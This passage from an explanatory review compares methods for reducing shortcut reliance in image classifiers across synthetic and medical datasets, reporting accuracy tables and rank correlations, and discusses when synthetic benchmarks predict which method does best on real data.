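The scores on digits did not carry over to X-rays. Adversarial training reached 96% on digits but only 64% on X-rays. It trailed rebalancing by one point on digits and by 20 points on X-rays, so a researcher who had tested only on digits would have thought the choice between the two methods hardly mattered.

The methods did rank similarly on digits and on the medical datasets. The rank correlation is 0.98 between digits and X-rays and 0.89 between digits and eye scans, where 1 would mean the same order. Either of the two best methods on digits would have been a good choice for both medical tasks. But the three experiments were very similar, each with one labelled cue of the same strength, and four of the ten methods are versions of other methods in the group with rebalancing added.

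Leftover information about the cue doesn't fully explain why adversarial training did poorly on X-rays. After that training, a simple classifier recovered the patient's sex from the representation with 69% accuracy, compared with 59% for stroke thickness in the digits. But it recovered the eye-scan filter with 76% accuracy, and adversarial training did well on eye scans. The X-ray task may have been harder. On the original test images, standard training scored 79% for X-rays, 96% for digits and 99% for eye scans.

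The study also varied the strength of the correlation in training. On digits, repairs made no substantial difference until the conditional prevalence (the share of images with the cue that also had its usual label) rose above 85%. On X-rays, several repairs helped at 70% to 85%. Models therefore do not always rely more readily on an artificial cue than on a real one, and a test on digits at 80% would have missed a problem in the X-rays.

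Müller and Berens measured reliance on only one cue per dataset, so the best X-ray models may still use shortcuts unrelated to sex.

### When the ranking changes

Delzer and Bender found less agreement when they compared five repairs on synthetic and medical images. In their synthetic images, the core feature is the brightness of a small square and the cue is the brightness of the background. The medical images were the tissue samples from two hospitals and pictures of ovarian follicles, where the follicle's size is a misleading cue to its maturity. For the squares and tissue, they made either one or two of the four groups rare. The average accuracies across groups were:

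| Repair | Squares, two rare groups | Tissue, two rare groups | Squares, one rare group | Tissue, one rare group | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 55.3% | 68.1% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced data | 52.1% | 63.2% | 73.9% | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| Group DRO | 61.3% | 72.6% | 77.1% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| Projecting out the cue | 78.6% | 72.1% | 85.2% | 81.5% | 76.6% |
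| Penalising sensitivity to the cue | 79.6% | 81.3% | 92.4% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | 94.5% | 78.7% | 91.5% | 75.4% | 83.9% |

CFKD edits images until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher then checks whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

The ranking of repairs on squares was a fairly good guide to their ranking on tissue when there were two rare groups, but the order was almost reversed when there was only one. Retraining the last layer was the worst repair for squares but the best for tissue, and the two best repairs for squares did not help with tissue at all.

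Delzer and Bender suggest that simple features such as brightness are easier to separate in a network's early layers, which retraining the last layer doesn't change, while more complex features are easier to separate near the end. If so, testing with a simple planted cue could understate how well a method works on natural images, as well as overstate it.

Some of these differences may be luck, because the researchers chose settings using only two validation images from each rare group, except for the follicles. CFKD also had an advantage because a model trained on unbiased data, rather than a human expert, served as its teacher. Bender helped develop CFKD.

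The number of shortcuts in a dataset may matter more than how realistic its images are when predicting how methods will rank on another dataset. Shrestha and colleagues tested standard training and seven repairs on Biased MNIST, on celebrity photographs and on questions about photographs. The methods' ranking on the questions had a correlation of 0.67 with their ranking on Biased MNIST, but −0.07 with their ranking on the celebrity photographs. Learning from Failure came first on Biased MNIST and second on the questions, but last on the celebrity photographs. This may be because the questions and Biased MNIST both involve many possible shortcuts, while the celebrity test targets only one. The evidence is only suggestive, because it covers just eight methods, with single runs on the two photographic datasets.

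Datasets of photographs also disagree with one another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best method on Waterbirds, which consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. To explain such differences, they measured how much of a task's difficulty comes from the known spurious correlation:

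K = log [P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | standard model)].

Both probabilities are for the worst group, and the reweighted model is trained with more weight on rare groups. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds, so reweighting helps a lot there. It is −0.47 for NICO++, which suggests that the known correlation isn't the main difficulty.

Bell and colleagues recommend choosing a method that does well on the benchmark with the most similar K. In five of eight tests, this did at least as well as choosing by average performance across benchmarks. But it never did more than 2.3 points better, and in one test it did 7.7 points worse.

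Planted correlations may also be unrealistically strong. On one measure of how widespread bias is, *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) gives existing benchmarks a score of 1, compared with 0.08 for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 0.15 for COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset. Müller and Berens defend their 95% correlation by pointing to the COVID-19 X-rays that DeGrave and colleagues studied, where almost all the positive images in one widely used dataset came from a single source. Both views could be right, since merging collections can create much stronger correlations than sampling from one. Testing each repair at several correlation strengths would cover both cases.

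Strength isn't the only difference. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* argues that coloured digits, Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs all have simple cues whose relationship with the label changes sharply. Those conditions favour methods that use group labels, but subtler changes involving many features may not.

### Matching the data to the question

Synthetic data are most useful for finding out how a repair works, including whether it increases reliance on a second cue and how strong that cue has to be for this to happen. They are less useful for deciding which method to use in a hospital. A method that does badly on synthetic images can still be useful, as last-layer retraining on the tissue images shows.

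Real images with planted cues, such as Adebayo and colleagues' tagged X-rays, can show how often an inspection method misses a shortcut in realistic pictures, but not that the method will find shortcuts nobody planted. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) tests a method for ranking the features a classifier uses. The researchers selected training photographs of fireboats and lifeboats so that water jets became a shortcut. They describe recovering the water jets as a check on the ranking, not as a discovery.

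Only natural data can show which shortcuts a particular archive contains, or how accurate a repaired model is for the patients it will serve. Researchers can combine synthetic and natural data by planting a second cue in real images, repairing the natural shortcut and measuring whether the model then relies more on the planted cue. If it does, the repair can shift a model towards another cue in that dataset. If it doesn't, the model may still have shifted towards a natural cue that nobody measured.
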